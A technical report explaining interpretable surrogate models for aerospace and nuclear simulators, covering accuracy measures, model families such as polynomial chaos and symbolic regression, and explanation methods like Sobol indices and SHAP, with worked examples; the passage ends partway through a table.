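# Interpretable surrogate models in aerospace and nuclear engineering: what explanation adds beyond accuracy

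## What is a surrogate model, and when is one interpretable?

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slower simulator, a program that calculates from physical laws how, for example, air flows round a wing or heat moves through a reactor core. Engineers fit the surrogate to a limited number of the simulator's results and then use it in the simulator's place. Surrogates are also called emulators, metamodels and response surfaces. Aerospace and nuclear engineers use them for work ranging from the first sketches of a vehicle to the study of reactor accidents.

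A surrogate is interpretable when a specialist can read the model itself, such as a short formula or a few curves, and check it against known physics. Many surrogates are not interpretable, because engineers often prefer flexible models such as neural networks, which have thousands of fitted parameters that a reader cannot interpret individually.

### Why engineers replace simulators

A single simulator run may take minutes, hours or days on a high-performance computer, according to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026). One such run is usually practical, but most engineering questions need many.

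Surrogates can save a great deal of time in hypersonic design, which concerns vehicles that fly at more than about five times the speed of sound. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (Shukla, Redding and colleagues, 2026) studied a family of blunted nose shapes. One flow solution took 20.7 hours on 400 processor cores, while the surrogate took 0.18 seconds per shape. It evaluated 1,001 shapes in about three minutes, which would have taken the simulator more than two years on the same machine. However, the researchers first had to simulate 37 shapes, which took up to 310,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one core working for one hour).

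Detailed simulations are also too slow for several tasks in nuclear engineering. To calibrate a model, engineers adjust its uncertain parameters until its output matches measurements. For a reactor cooling loop, this can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of runs, according to *Posterior-Guided Adaptive Surrogate Refinement for Efficient Bayesian Calibration* (2026). A surrogate reduces the number of runs of the detailed model, but building one may still take hundreds or thousands. Risk analysts want to follow tens of thousands of accident sequences as they branch. PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University, has a digital twin, a computer counterpart that runs alongside it. The detailed simulations take about 2 hours or 8.6 hours each on a computing cluster, according to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026), so the twin relies on surrogates and other simplified models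 to keep pace with the reactor.

### How engineers build and test a surrogate

A simulator can be written as a function $y = f(x)$. The inputs $x$ might be a wing's angle to the airflow or the height of a control rod, and the output $y$ is the quantity the engineer cares about, such as drag or temperature. The surrogate $\hat{f}(x)$ should approximate $f(x)$ for the inputs where engineers intend to use it.

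Building a surrogate starts with choosing sample points, which statisticians call the design of experiments. Each point requires a simulator run, so engineers spread the points to cover as much of the input range as they can. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) name Latin hypercube sampling as a common choice. This method divides the range of each input into as many equal slices as there are runs and places one run in each slice. Engineers can also use a plain grid when there are few inputs. The PUR-1 team, for example, moved the control rods in steps of 0.1 cm.

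The engineers then run the simulator at every chosen point, pick a mathematical form for the surrogate, and adjust its parameters until it reproduces the results as closely as possible. A flexible enough form can match those results exactly and still be wrong between them, so the engineers test the surrogate on runs they did not use to fit it. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) kept back 1,100 of their 11,000 runs of MAAP, a widely used reactor accident code, for testing. Shukla and colleagues had far too few runs for that, so they left out one nose shape, fitted the surrogate to the other 16 or 19 in its group, tested it on the missing shape, and repeated this for each shape. If the surrogate tests poorly, the engineers change its form or run the simulator more times.

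In *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI*, Semenova (2025) criticizes the lack of standard practice in surrogate modelling, from the sampling design to the choice of error measure. This lack makes accuracy figures from different studies hard to compare.

Even a perfect score shows only that the surrogate matches the simulator. This comparison is part of verification, which means showing that engineers built a model correctly. Validation means determining whether a model represents reality well enough for its intended use, and it requires evidence about the real aircraft or reactor. If the simulator predicts the wrong place for airflow to separate from a wing, an accurate surrogate will reproduce the error.

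### What the error measures measure

Suppose the test set holds $N$ runs, with simulator results $y_i$, surrogate predictions $\hat{y}_i$, and $\bar{y}$ the average of the simulator results. Three measures recur in the literature:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}$$

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

$$\text{maximum error} = \max_i |y_i-\hat{y}_i|$$

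Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives the typical size of an error, in the units of the output. Because it squares each error before averaging, a few large errors raise it sharply. R² compares the surrogate's errors with the spread of the results. It equals 1 for a perfect surrogate, 0 for one no better than always predicting the average, and less than 0 for one that does worse. Maximum error is the largest error in the test set. Errors elsewhere in the input range may be larger, since the test set covers only some of it.

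RMSE, maximum error and R² can give very different impressions of the same surrogate's accuracy. In an invented example, a surrogate predicts ten temperatures, nine of them wrong by 1 kelvin and the tenth by 20. The RMSE is 6.4 kelvin and the maximum error is 20 kelvin. R² also depends on how much the true temperatures vary. If their standard deviation is 100 kelvin, R² is 0.996, but if it is 7 kelvin, the same errors give an R² of 0.17.

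Shukla and colleagues' surrogate for hypersonic nose shapes predicted peak heating with an error of only 5.29%, but its R² was 0.26. Peak heating varied little from one shape to the next, and the surrogate captured about a quarter of that variation. Among the designs with the best trade-offs, peak heating differed by just 4.42%, less than the surrogate's error, so Shukla and colleagues advise against choosing a design by peak heating.

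A high R² can also hide errors that matter in practice. The reactor surrogate of Jeong and colleagues predicted ten quantities, including pressures, temperatures and water levels, over 72 hours of an accident that begins with the loss of cooling water to safety equipment. Across the 1,100 test accidents, its median R² was 0.938, and only 3.2% of the accidents had an R² below zero. For half of the test accidents, the researchers also checked whether the surrogate predicted the peak core-exit temperature to within 100 kelvin of the simulator's value, and the time when that temperature reached 1,477 kelvin to within an hour. It failed at least one of these checks in 21.3% of those accidents. The researchers chose the tolerances themselves, and these carry no regulatory weight, but the gap between 3% and 21% is wide enough to matter whatever the exact thresholds.

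How a surrogate is tested matters as much as which accuracy measure is used. When Jeong and colleagues gave their surrogate the true state of the plant and had it predict only the next 15 minutes, the RMSE was about 0.5% of each quantity's range. In practice the surrogate has to build each prediction on its own previous ones, and over the full accident the RMSE rose to 4.7%. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, found a similar gap in other fields. They built 432 surrogates for design problems in areas such as materials science, and compared several scores with how well each surrogate picked designs. The rank correlation was as low as 0.33 for R² (1 would be a perfect match), but 0.89 to 0.99 for a test that imitated the actual search. A poorly chosen test can therefore make a surrogate look better than it will prove in use, and some of what an explanation seems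 to add beyond accuracy may be available from a better test.

### Two things called "surrogate"

In machine learning, "surrogate" also has a second meaning. Researchers sometimes explain an opaque learned model by fitting a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to its predictions, and they call the simple model a surrogate too. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) reserves "surrogate" for a model that imitates a simulator and calls the explanatory model a "proxy". This report uses the same terms from here on.

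A surrogate is built to save computing time and doesn't need to be readable, whereas a proxy is useless if nobody can read it. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, likens proxies to the toy models of science, the drastically simplified models that physicists and economists use to understand a complicated phenomenon. Unlike those toy models, which are about something in the world, a proxy is about another model.

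An engineer may well train a neural network to imitate a flow simulator, then train a decision tree to imitate the network. The tree is then three steps removed from the aircraft, and each step can introduce error. The tree is fitted to the network's predictions, without using the simulator's results or data from the aircraft. A high R² between the tree and the network therefore shows only that those two models agree.

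### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The plainest interpretable surrogate is a weighted sum,

$$\hat{f}(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i x_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $m$ is the number of inputs, and each coefficient $w_i$ states how much the prediction changes when input $x_i$ rises by one unit. If the coefficient for speed in a drag model came out negative where drag ought to grow with speed, an aerodynamicist would notice at a glance. A single decision tree is readable in a similar way, as a sequence of if-then rules. Combine several hundred trees and the readability goes, even though each tree remains simple.

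For models of that kind, the alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training to describe the model's behaviour. Examples include a ranking of the inputs by influence, a description of how the prediction changes as one input varies, and a proxy. Post-hoc methods are attractive because they work on almost any model, but their explanations are usually simplifications. An explanation's value depends on its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes. A reader can see what an interpretable model calculates even if the model is wrong about the physics, whereas a post-hoc explanation can leave the reader wrong about the calculation as well.

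A model with a readable form can still be hard to understand. Palar and colleagues give the example of the Lorenz system, whose equations are short and fully transparent but whose solutions are too intricate for anyone to predict by reading the equations. They conclude that an interpretable model needs comprehensible behaviour as well as a transparent form. By that standard, interpretability comes in degrees and depends partly on the reader.

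They also warn against treating an explanation as a substitute for validation or for uncertainty quantification, which attaches a justified error range or probability to each prediction. An engineer can know why a surrogate predicts 900 kelvin without knowing whether the true figure might be 1,100. An explanation also doesn't automatically provide physical insight, meaning knowledge of how the real system's inputs cause its outputs. Engineers want to understand the system, as Saves and colleagues observe, but many explanation methods describe the surrogate, including its quirks.

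### Trust and trustworthiness

Advocates of explanation often argue that it builds trust. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, distinguish trust, which is a user's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Either can exist without the other. Users may rely on a system where it is unsafe if they overestimate it, or not use a sound one if they underestimate it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do.

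Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with principles of AI ethics. Of these, 108 discussed it in the context of transparency and explainability, and many assumed that explanations would create trust. Where the papers had evidence, it was mixed. More trust is also a doubtful goal, because an explanation that makes an engineer more confident in a bad surrogate does harm. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, set the more useful aim of enabling outsiders to judge a system's trustworthiness accurately. An explanation may help with that judgement, and so may a test result or a record of past performance.

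### Four uses of a surrogate

How much anyone needs from a surrogate depends on what happens after it makes a prediction.

Wrong predictions do the least harm when engineers use a surrogate to explore designs. Saves and colleagues, for instance, used surrogates to study a hybrid-electric aircraft and find which design choices mattered most. An error at this stage can waste effort or hide a good design, but the engineers can still run the simulator on the few candidates they like. Shukla and colleagues recommend this check. They scanned 561 flight angles for a second hypersonic vehicle and estimate that a few tens of simulator runs would confirm the best ones.

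Producing evidence for approval is more demanding, because the surrogate's predictions become part of the case that a design is safe. An aircraft maker needs a loads database, which records the aerodynamic forces on the structure across many flight conditions. *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations* (Zafar, 2026) cautions that predictions good enough for preliminary design may not be reliable enough for such a database or for certification. A reactor risk study built on thousands of surrogate runs has the same problem, since nobody will repeat them all with the simulator.

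A surrogate can also advise an operator during an event, when the operator has little time, alarms to deal with, and no chance to request a simulator run. For this use, Jeong and colleagues restricted their surrogate's physical measurements to quantities visible from the control room. In their tests, however, the surrogate also received the times at which pumps and other safety equipment would start or stop later in the accident, which a real operator would not know. When they froze that information at its initial values, in a differently trained version of the model, the median R² dropped to −4.68.

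The last use is in a control system, where software uses the surrogate's prediction to adjust the machine without waiting for a person. Jeong and colleagues list autonomous reactor control among the applications that need predictions faster than a conventional accident code can produce them. An explanation alongside each prediction is of little help here, because no one has time to read it before the system acts. People have to study the model beforehand, while engineers can still change it, or afterwards, when investigators want to know what went wrong.

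## How are interpretable surrogates built, and what can be read from them?

Six model families are the usual candidates for a surrogate that engineers can read directly. Each builds its prediction from simpler pieces, so its readability depends mainly on how many pieces it has and how complicated they are.

### Polynomial chaos expansions

A plain weighted sum cannot represent a curve. Nor can it represent an interaction, which occurs when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Polynomials can do both, because they contain powers and products of the inputs. A polynomial chaos expansion is a polynomial surrogate designed for uncertain inputs (the name has nothing to do with chaotic systems). *Surrogate modeling for uncertainty quantification in nonlinear dynamics* (2025) counts it among the most popular surrogates for uncertainty quantification. Its form is

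$$\hat{f}(x) = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} c_\alpha \Psi_\alpha(x), \qquad \Psi_\alpha(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \psi_{\alpha_i}(x_i).$$

Each index $\alpha$ lists the polynomial degree of each input. With three inputs, $\alpha = (2, 0, 1)$ denotes a term of degree 2 in $x_1$ and degree 1 in $x_3$ that leaves out $x_2$. Each term has a coefficient $c_\alpha$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of terms the engineers keep.

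The engineers first describe each input by a probability distribution and choose polynomials to match it. *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis* (Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret, 2016) lists the standard pairings, such as Legendre polynomials for uniform inputs on [−1, 1] and Hermite polynomials for normal inputs. With the right scaling, the average product of two different polynomials is 0 and the average square of each is 1. The constant term is therefore the mean of the output, and the square of any other coefficient is the variance that its term contributes.

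Engineers fit the expansion by setting a maximum total degree, typically three to five, and choosing the coefficients that minimize the squared error over the simulator runs. An expansion with $m$ inputs and maximum degree $p$ has $(m+p)!/(m!\,p!)$ coefficients, which is 20 for three inputs and degree 3 but 15,504 for fifteen inputs and degree 5. A common rule of thumb is two or three runs per coefficient, so the larger expansion would need more than 30,000 runs.

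Most of those terms are usually unnecessary. The survey *Sparse Polynomial Chaos Expansions* (2020) reports that in expansions of real-world models, most coefficients are zero or their sizes fall off quickly. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) describes a common way to exploit this, in which the least-angle regression algorithm produces a series of expansions with more and more terms, engineers pick one by validation, and ordinary least squares then sets its coefficients. Le Gratiet and colleagues recommend testing an expansion by leaving out one run at a time, as Shukla and colleagues did with their nose shapes. For a least-squares fit, a formula gives the leave-one-out error without refitting.

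A specialist can check the sign and size of the low-order terms directly. Palar and colleagues note that high-order interaction terms are hard to picture. The coefficients also don't make it obvious whether the surface has one low point or several. A reader can still learn from an expansion with fifty terms, but mostly from the variance shares calculated from its coefficients.

### Additive models with pairwise terms

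A generalized additive model replaces the polynomial terms with curves of any shape, one for each input. Adding terms for pairs of inputs gives the form that Koike (2026), in *BAM*, discusses:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

An engineer can plot every $f_i$ as a curve and every $f_{ij}$ as a contour map. Anyone could then compute a prediction by hand by reading one value off each plot and adding them up. These values also explain the prediction by showing how much each term contributes to it.

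Statisticians introduced these models in the 1980s and fitted the curves with splines, which are smooth chains of short polynomial pieces. A newer version, the explainable boosting machine, uses decision trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes how the algorithm works through the inputs one at a time. For each input, it fits a shallow tree to the model's current errors using only that input, then adds the result to that input's curve. It repeats this cycle many times. All the trees for one input add up to a single curve, so the model can be read, whereas large collections of trees normally can't. The algorithm also averages over models fitted to random resamples of the data, a step called bagging.

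With 12 inputs there are 66 possible pairs, too many for most people to inspect. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses the FAST algorithm to select the most important pairs. Explainable boosting machines can also include three-way terms, but the standard overview plots leave these out, so they don't fully show a model that has such terms.

Koike argues that the curves and contour maps from current methods are often so irregular that specialists cannot check them against what they know. He instead restricts each pairwise term to one smooth hump or hollow, with a position, a height, a tilt and separate widths on each side. The algorithm chooses the pairs during training. The main tests used 15 such terms on data such as house prices and bicycle rentals, so they don't show whether so few simple shapes would be enough for a flow or reactor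 simulator.

The wind-farm researchers instead propose training the most accurate model they can, then having an expert remove or add terms, even though the result may be less accurate. This lets the expert correct the model, which is harder to do with a neural network.

### Gaussian processes with one length scale per input

A Gaussian process, which many engineers call kriging, predicts the output at a new point from the runs around it. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how strongly the outputs at two points should resemble each other. A common choice is

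$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(x_i - x_i')^2}{\theta_i^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ sets the overall size of the variation and each $\theta_i$ is the length scale of one input. With $n$ simulator runs at the points $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$, the prediction is

$$\hat{f}(x) = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\, k(x, x^{(j)}),$$

where $\mu$ is a constant and the weights $a_j$ make the surrogate reproduce every run. Fitting means finding the values of $\sigma^2$ and the length scales under which the observed results would have been most probable. No formula gives the best length scales, so a computer has to search for them.

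The prediction has one term per run, which makes it unreadable, but there are only $m$ length scales, and they carry some information. If the engineers first scale all inputs to the same range, a short length scale means the output can change quickly as that input changes. A very long one often means the input barely affects the prediction. Palar and colleagues mention this technique, called automatic relevance determination, as a way to screen out unimportant inputs during fitting.

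Length scales are a poor way to rank inputs by importance, though. An input with a strong linear effect can have a long length scale, because the output doesn't curve as that input changes. A Gaussian process is therefore only partly interpretable, and engineers usually explain it with the same post-hoc methods they use for a neural network. Its main advantage is that it gives an error estimate with each prediction. This estimate grows with distance from existing simulator runs, which helps engineers decide where to run the simulator next.

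### Sparse regression for equations of motion

Some surrogates have to imitate how a system changes over time, such as the pitching of an aircraft or the power of a reactor. Instead of fitting the whole history, engineers can look for the equation that generates it. The best-known method is SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. It assumes that the rate of change of each state variable is a sum of a few simple functions,

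$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \xi_k\, g_k(z_1, \dots, z_d),$$

where $z$ is one of the $d$ state variables and the engineers supply the library of candidate functions $g_k$. They estimate the rates of change from recorded or simulated histories, fit all the coefficients $\xi_k$ by least squares, set the small ones to zero, and refit the rest. They repeat this until the list of surviving terms stops changing.

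For a damped pendulum, the library might include powers of the angle, powers of the angular speed and the sine of the angle. A successful fit for the angular acceleration keeps only a term proportional to the sine of the angle, which represents gravity, and a term proportional to the angular speed, which represents damping. An engineer can recognize both and compare their coefficients with known values.

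The result depends heavily on the library. Without the sine function, the method would probably combine the angle and its cube, which works for moderate swings and fails for large ones. A bigger library makes omissions less likely but gives the method more chances to pick wrong terms. With three state variables and polynomials up to degree five, each equation has 56 candidate terms. Palar and colleagues caution that SINDy models need careful pruning to stay readable. The state of a detailed flow simulation can consist of millions of numbers, so engineers usually compress it into a few patterns first. The equations then describe the strengths of those patterns, which may have no simple physical meaning.

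### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression also produces a formula, but the computer searches for the formula's structure as well as its coefficients. The usual method is genetic programming, which starts with many random formulas built from operations such as addition, division and square roots, and scores each against the simulator runs. It then alters and recombines the better ones and repeats the process over many generations. A penalty on length keeps the formulas short. Engineers often ask for the best formula at each length, so that they can decide whether an extra term improves accuracy enough to justify a longer formula.

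With a short formula, an engineer can check whether the units agree, whether drag grows with the square of speed, and whether the prediction stays sensible as a quantity approaches zero. These checks are difficult with any other surrogate. Palar and colleagues see such formulas as useful in preliminary design, where quick estimates let engineers compare many options. They also warn that genetic programming can produce convoluted and incomprehensible expressions unless the user controls their complexity. The search is also partly random, so two runs may return different formulas that fit about equally well. A formula that looks like a physical law may therefore be one of several good approximations.

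### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In an ordinary neural network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed curve. Training adjusts the weights. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network instead learns the curves themselves. Each connection carries an adjustable curve of one variable, usually a spline, and the units only add up the results. With one intermediate layer of $Q$ units, the network is

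$$\hat{f}(x) = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \Phi_q\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_{q,i}(x_i)\right).$$

The design comes from a theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from sums and functions of one variable. For example, $x_1 x_2 = \frac{1}{4}\left[(x_1 + x_2)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2\right]$. *Bridging Theory and Data* (2026), which uses these networks to correct predictions of nuclear masses, notes that data in such fields are often scarce as well as complex. The same is true of the data used to train surrogates for slow simulators.

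Researchers can turn a trained network into a formula. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Thermoelectric Materials Design* (2025) did this for materials that convert heat into electricity. The researchers removed the connections that contributed little, then replaced the spline on each remaining connection with functions from a fixed dictionary, which included powers up to the fifth. They chose a simpler function over a complicated combination wherever the simpler one matched the spline with an R² of at least 0.996.

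The final formula approximates the network one curve at a time, and small mismatches can add up as one curve feeds into another, so engineers who want to use the formula should test it against the simulator directly. A network's size can also make it hard to interpret. A network with 12 inputs, five intermediate units and one output has 65 curves, and the last five are hard to relate to anything physical because their inputs are sums of other curves. Even the product above would appear in the network as two parabolas, and a reader might not recognize it.

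### Sobol indices, with a worked example

Post-hoc methods explain an opaque surrogate by running it many times, which is practical because the surrogate is fast. The definitions below assume that the inputs vary independently.

Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each input, or from each combination of inputs. Let $V$ be the total variance of $y$. The first-order index of $x_i$ is

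$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{V}, \qquad V_i = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\big).$$

To compute $V_i$, one fixes $x_i$, averages the output over all the other inputs, and finds the variance of that average as $x_i$ changes. $V_{ij}$ is the variance due to $x_i$ and $x_j$ together, minus what each contributes alone, and $S_{ij} = V_{ij}/V$. The total index $S_i^T$ is the sum of every index that involves $x_i$, including those for its interactions.

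Take the function

$$y = 3x_1 + x_2 + 3x_1x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. Each input has a mean of 0, so its variance is its mean square:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_i) = \int_{-1}^{1} \frac{x^2}{2}\,dx = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Multiplying a quantity by 3 multiplies its variance by 9. Because the inputs are independent with mean 0, the variance of $x_1x_2$ is $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{9}$. The three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add.

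| Term | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| $3x_1$ | $9 \times \frac{1}{3} = 3$ | $\frac{9}{13} \approx 0.69$ |
| $x_2$ | $\frac{1}{3}$ | $\frac{1}{13} \approx 0.08$ |
| $3x_1x_2$ | $9 \times \frac{1}{9} = 1$ | $\frac{3}{13} \approx 0.23$ |
| Total | $\frac{13}{3} \approx 4.33$ | 1 |

Alone, $x_2$ accounts for only 8% of the variance and looks negligible. Its total index is $\frac{1}{13} + \frac{3}{13} = \frac{4}{13}$, so it contributes to about 31% of the variance. An engineer who relied on the first-order index and fixed $x_2$ at its midpoint, 0, would be left with $y = 3x_1$, which loses that 31%. The total index of $x_1$ is $\frac{12}{13}$, or about 0.92. The two total indices sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

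A polynomial chaos expansion gives the same figures without further calculation. The scaled Legendre polynomial of degree 1 is $\sqrt{3}\,x$, so the coefficients of the three terms are $\sqrt{3}$, $1/\sqrt{3}$ and 1, and their squares are the variances in the table. For other surrogates, engineers estimate the indices by random sampling. Sampling usually takes 1,000 to 10,000 evaluations per index, according to Le Gratiet and colleagues, which is rarely practical with a slow simulator.

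Palar and colleagues recommend computing such indices even for readable models. In the example, the coefficients of $3x_1$ and $3x_1x_2$ are equal, but the first term contributes three times as much variance, so coefficients alone are not a reliable measure of importance. The indices also depend on the input ranges. If $x_2$ ran from 0 to 2 instead, the same function would give shares of 0.90 for $x_1$, 0.025 for $x_2$ and 0.075 for the interaction, and the total index of $x_2$ would fall from 31% to 10%. Engineers choose these ranges in design work, so an importance ranking partly reflects their choice.

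### Partial dependence

Sobol indices don't show whether raising an input raises or lowers the output. A partial dependence plot shows the direction and shape of the average effect. For input $x_i$ it displays

$$\hat{f}_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{-i}}\big[\hat{f}(x_i, x_{-i})\big],$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for all the other inputs. In practice, a program sets $x_i$ to one value, averages the surrogate's predictions over many combinations of the other inputs, and repeats this along the range of $x_i$.

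In the worked example, the slope of $y$ with respect to $x_2$ is $1 + 3x_1$, which runs from −2 to 4 depending on $x_1$. Raising $x_2$ therefore lowers $y$ for a third of the range of $x_1$. The partial dependence on $x_2$ hides this because it averages the slopes into a straight line with slope 1. Engineers can reveal it by also drawing individual conditional expectation curves, one for each combination of the other inputs. Curves that aren't parallel indicate an interaction.

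If the inputs are correlated, both kinds of plot may include combinations of input values that never occur. A related method, accumulated local effects, averages the effect of small changes in an input over realistic combinations only.

### Shapley values

Shapley values explain a single prediction by dividing the difference between it and the average prediction among the inputs. The idea comes from game theory, where Shapley values share out the winnings of a team according to what each player adds. The value for input $i$ is

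$$\phi_i = \sum_{U \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|U|!\,(m - |U| - 1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(U \cup \{i\}) - v(U)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $m$ inputs and $|U|$ is the number of inputs in the subset $U$. For explaining a prediction, $v(U)$ is the average prediction when the inputs in $U$ have their actual values and the others vary. The bracket is the change that comes from fixing input $i$ as well, and the formula averages this change over every order in which one could fix the inputs. The values always add up to the prediction minus the overall average.

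Two inputs can be fixed in only two orders. At $x_1 = -0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the example function gives $y = -1.75$, and its overall average is 0. Fixing $x_2$ first changes the average from 0 to 0.5. Fixing it after $x_1$ changes the result from −1.5 to −1.75, a difference of −0.25. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is the mean of 0.5 and −0.25, which is 0.125. The same calculation gives −1.875 for $x_1$, and the two values add up to −1.75.

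The number of input subsets doubles with each extra input and reaches 4,096 for 12 inputs, so software often estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets. SHAP, the most widely used framework, includes several such methods, along with faster exact methods for certain kinds of model. Averaging each input's absolute SHAP values over many points gives a ranking of the inputs for the whole model.

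The same formula can divide variance among the inputs. Each input receives its first-order share and half of every pairwise interaction it is involved in, which in the example gives 0.81 for $x_1$ and 0.19 for $x_2$. Unlike total Sobol indices, these shares add to 1, but they do not show how much of an input's importance comes from interactions.

### Global and local proxy models

A global proxy approximates an opaque surrogate over the whole input range. Engineers use it to check whether a short description can capture most of the surrogate's behaviour. If the example function were the surrogate, the best weighted sum of the inputs would be $3x_1 + x_2$. Its R² would be $\frac{10}{13}$, or 0.77, and it would leave out the interaction.

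A local proxy only has to match the surrogate near one point. The standard method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It creates many slightly altered versions of the point, runs the surrogate on each, gives more weight to the closer ones, and fits a simple model such as a weighted sum. In symbols, it chooses

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; L(\hat{f}, g, \pi_x) + \psi(g),$$

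where $L$ is the mismatch between the simple model $g$ and the surrogate, $\pi_x$ gives the weights around the point $x$, and $\psi(g)$ penalizes complexity. The user has to decide how large the neighbourhood is, and the explanation can change with that choice.

At $x_1 = -0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, a local weighted sum for the example function has coefficients of 4.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$, although the Shapley value of $x_2$ at the same point was positive. Both are correct, because the Shapley value compares the current setting of $x_2$ with its whole range, while the local coefficient describes the effect of a small change from that setting. An engineer deciding whether to increase $x_2$ slightly needs the coefficient.

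### How these methods fit into engineering work

Palar and colleagues organize the methods by the task an engineer faces, from planning the simulator runs to presenting the results. When there are many inputs and few runs available, they suggest a quick screening method such as the Morris method, which changes one input at a time from several starting points. Engineers can then use Sobol indices to rank the inputs over the whole design space, and partial dependence plots and SHAP values to compare trends with known physics.

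SHAP values are also useful when two goals conflict, such as increasing lift and reducing drag. An engineer can compute them for both quantities across the designs with the best trade-offs. Inputs that raise both lift and drag cause the conflict. If changing an input raises lift and lowers drag, the engineer can make that change.

Another task is to reduce the number of inputs. The survey highlights active subspaces, the combinations of inputs along which the output changes most. The method averages products of the surrogate's slopes over the input range and extracts the dominant directions. For $\sin(x_1 + x_2)$, only the sum of the two inputs matters, so a single curve describes the whole function. The remaining tasks are designing for uncertain conditions and making results understandable to their users. For uncertain conditions, the survey cites a re-entry capsule study in which SHAP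 values and partial dependence plots revealed a complex discontinuity in the trajectory.

Palar and colleagues favour SHAP and similar methods for diagnosing a surrogate, despite the computation they require. They also advise against elaborate explanations where a simple model such as linear regression is accurate enough.

Saves and colleagues applied several of these methods to DRAGON, a hybrid-electric airliner concept from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. It would carry 150 passengers over 2,750 nautical miles, with gas turbines generating electricity for many small fans. The researchers studied how 12 design choices affect the mass of fuel burned on a mission. Ten were continuous, such as wing sweep, and two were categorical: the electrical architecture, with 17 options, and turbine placement, with two.

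They ran the simulator 1,000 times, with each run taking two to five minutes. They fitted a form of Gaussian process to 300 of the runs and tested it on the other 700, where the RMSE was 1.42%. Because Sobol indices don't suit categorical inputs, they used SHAP values and partial dependence instead.

The fan pressure ratio (how much each fan compresses the air) and the wing sweep had the most influence. Three inputs describing the shape of the horizontal tail and one setting the take-off distance together accounted for less than 1% of the explained importance. Fuel mass fell as the sweep increased to about 30 degrees, then rose again. Sweep also mattered more at high fan pressure ratios. A ranking alone would not show the turning point or this interaction, both of which are useful to a designer choosing a wing.

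The electrical architecture ranked notably higher by SHAP values than by partial dependence. Saves and colleagues trust the SHAP ranking more, because SHAP treats continuous and categorical inputs alike, whereas partial dependence needs an improvised measure for categories. By SHAP values, the architectures with 36 or 40 motors on only two generators used the most fuel. Ignoring other design constraints, one with eight motors on four generators and another with 12 motors on six looked best.

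These findings depend on the accuracy of the simulator, which used simplified physics to keep each run short. The researchers suspect that it underestimates the effect of turbine placement and suggest a more detailed study. They also think the small rises and dips in the plots for unimportant inputs are probably artefacts of the surrogate. However, they go too far in concluding that the analysis explored the effects of battery energy density and wing stiffness, since neither was among the 12 inputs.

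## What can an explanation show that a test score cannot?

A test score measures how well a surrogate predicts under conditions like those in the test set. If all the test runs describe cruising flight, a high R² gives no information about take-off. A score also doesn't show which relation between inputs and output the surrogate relies on, and two surrogates with the same score can rely on different ones.

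The dynamic pressure of moving air, which largely determines lift and drag, is $q = \frac{1}{2}\rho V^2$, where $\rho$ is the density of the air and $V$ its speed. Near sea level the density is about 1.2 kg/m³, so $q = 0.6V^2$ in pascals. If engineers sample a simulator only at that density, they could end up with two candidate surrogates, $0.6V^2$ and $\frac{1}{2}\rho V^2$. Both have an R² of 1 on further runs near sea level. At an altitude of 10 km, where the air is about a third as dense, the first predicts roughly three times the true pressure and the second is still right. An engineer who reads the formulas will notice that density is missing from the first. Engineers often face the same kind of choice with real datasets, because quite different models can fit them about equally well.

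### A straight line through a curve

Now suppose the engineers fit a straight line to the dynamic pressure at many speeds, spread evenly between 50 and 100 m/s. Least squares gives

$$\hat{q} = 90V - 3250.$$

Its R² is about 0.993 and its RMSE is 112 pascals, on pressures that run from 1,500 to 6,000 pascals.

| Speed (m/s) | True pressure (Pa) | Straight line (Pa) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 240 | −1,450 | impossible value |
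| 50 | 1,500 | 1,250 | −17% |
| 75 | 3,375 | 3,500 | +4% |
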